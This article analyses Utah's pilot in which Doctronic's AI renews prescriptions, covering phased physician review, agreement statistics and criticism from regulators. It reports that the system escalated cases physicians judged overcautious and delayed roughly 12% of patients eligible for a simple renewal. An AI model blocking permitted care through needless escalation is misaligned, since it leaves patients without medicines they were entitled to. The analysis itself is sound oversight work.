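The agreement lists 192 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The laboratory exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes metformin and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, and the memo lists kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the results that can inform a renewal.

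The memo, dated 6 May, also proposed new safeguards after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised some of the choices.

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythm.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system should ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" should go to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory results and regular visits.
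- The system should never renew a short, tapering course of steroids by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

These triggers are specific enough to test. A tester could have an actor report black stools and check whether a physician receives the case. But the bleeding questions do not mention ticagrelor, which is on the list and also makes bleeding more likely. Clinicians reviewed the list before launch and had some drugs removed, yet flecainide stayed on it until others objected.

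The interview can also miss new kidney disease, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a pregnancy. A dispensing record shows none of these, but a full health record might. The Office considered making access to the full record compulsory, with a free video appointment as the alternative. It decided that Doctronic should only recommend these options and note why a patient declines. It reasoned that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, and that many physicians and pharmacists already renew prescriptions without the full record. The Office concedes in its memo that past records matter most for long-term illness, which is the subject of the trial.

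### Does 250 mean patients or prescriptions?

Under the agreement, review by physicians decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | A physician reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | A physician reviews every decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month |

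The agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients in total, as does Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead reports 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) repeats a version of this. The drug list has nine classes, so that would require 2,250 reviews. If 250 patients each renewed one drug, spread evenly over the list, physicians would review each drug once or twice before they stopped checking in advance.

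The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement in its first phase and more than 99% in its second. In phase 3, reviewers check a 5–10% sample, so on average 10 to 20 misses would occur by the time they found the first one.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the trial's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of these escalations overcautious.

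Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Neither article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% would be roughly 86–94%.

The percentages allow a calculation that the articles do not make. For every 1,000 cases, they imply:

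| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more than a renewal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System recommended renewal** | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| **System escalated** | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| **Total** | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

If the physicians' judgement is the reference, the system escalated 193 of the 258 cases that needed more than a renewal, or 75%, and failed to escalate the other 65. It also held up 87 of the 742 patients whose prescriptions a physician would simply have renewed, or 12%. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Simply lowering the threshold for approval would release some of the 87, but would probably also add to the 65. Doctronic would have to ask better questions or write better rules to reduce both numbers.

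The 65 cases can't be counted as injuries, because a physician who asks for a blood test may get a normal result and renew the same dose, and in phase 1 the physician asks before the patient gets the drug. Waiting for the test also has a risk, because the patient may run out of tablets. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated none of the disagreements it reported during the first three months above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

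The 65 also do not include every case that could have gone wrong. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the interview missed a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. Reviewers who were shown a recommendation may also have been inclined to accept it. A much better reference would come from an independent clinician who interviewed a sample of the same patients without seeing the AI's decision.

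### Where the 97% comes from

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with physicians. According to Fierce Healthcare, this is the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician approved, after a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. The second physician therefore approved the renewal in about two-thirds of those cases.

This method can only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the 91% of renewals that the first physician had approved. The second physician approves 6% of all renewals against the first's judgment. If the two physicians are interchangeable, the first should also approve 6% that the second would not, so both would approve only 85%.

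On the same assumption, both physicians would want more information in 3% of cases, so they would agree with each other 88% of the time. That is close to the 91% agreement between one physician and the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, likewise states that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. Some of the 65 cases therefore reflect ordinary differences between physicians. If only the 3% that neither physician approved count as misses, the share of cases needing escalation that the system escalated rises from 75% to 90%. But that comparison favors the AI, because it rechecks the AI's approvals and not the escalations that the first physician endorsed.

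Doctronic's founders co-wrote an earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits, which reported an even higher figure, 99.2%, for how often the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's. The study did not test renewals, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of those visits.

### The medical board, Mello and the state

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment, because patients may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also objected to treating renewals as low-risk administration, and the American College of Physicians (2026) called for strong safeguards.

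The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every decision, medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the trial at any time. Officials invited the board to review the data with them and later set up a joint working group.

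The reply is convincing for phase 1, when a physician must still approve the renewal. It is weaker for the later phases, which are the reason for the trial. The board wanted a clinician to assess each renewal, but in phase 3 clinicians would assess at most a tenth of renewals, plus the escalated cases. The changes proposed in May also suggest that the state would have benefited from consulting the board earlier.

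Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised two other concerns, which TechTarget summarises. One was that the contract did not make clear how far Doctronic would be accountable if errors injured patients. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but the company's terms of service included a clause that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would nearly always be $200. In its May memo, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals made in the trial. Its slides for the board list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements.

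Mello's other concern was "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add drugs, including injectables for diabetes. The Office's director would have to approve any change to the plan in writing, in consultation with the licensing division. However, the plan itself provides for regular updates to the system's "safety parameters", and under the agreement the count of reviewed patients does not restart after an update. Reviews of an early version could therefore help to justify less supervision of a later one. Federal scrutiny of such changes is unlikely. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

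The state's view of overcaution differed from the company's. In its data sheet, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said that the Office was not rushing to reduce it. Overcaution has little downside in phase 1, because physicians see every case anyway.

### Status in late 2026

The trial was still in phase 1 about seven months after its January launch, according to the last confirmed report. It is unclear how much review phase 2 will involve. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. With a 10% sample, physicians would review the decisions for about 100 of them.

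Nonalgorithmic cites figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most 26%. This is well below the 72% renewal rate, probably because the two figures have different denominators. A request can fail before the AI makes a recommendation, for example because the drug is not on the list or the patient gives up during the identity check. For patients, the lower figure may be the better guide to how often the service works.

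Doctronic also reports no adverse events. Even if none went unnoticed or unreported, fewer than 600 renewals are too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 200. Physicians were also checking the system's work, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform alone. Early in the trial, the Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, such as fewer missed doses, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

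The state has started an independent evaluation, which includes checking the data Doctronic reported. An outside team has separately tried to misuse the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

The agreement's twelve-month term ended on 24 October 2026, but it could be extended once, by up to a year. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients, which suggests that the state granted the extension. By then Utah had also approved three more clinical trials, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One will renew prescriptions, another will plan physiotherapy, and the third will let an AI system prescribe certain acne medicines, with clinicians' oversight reduced in phases.
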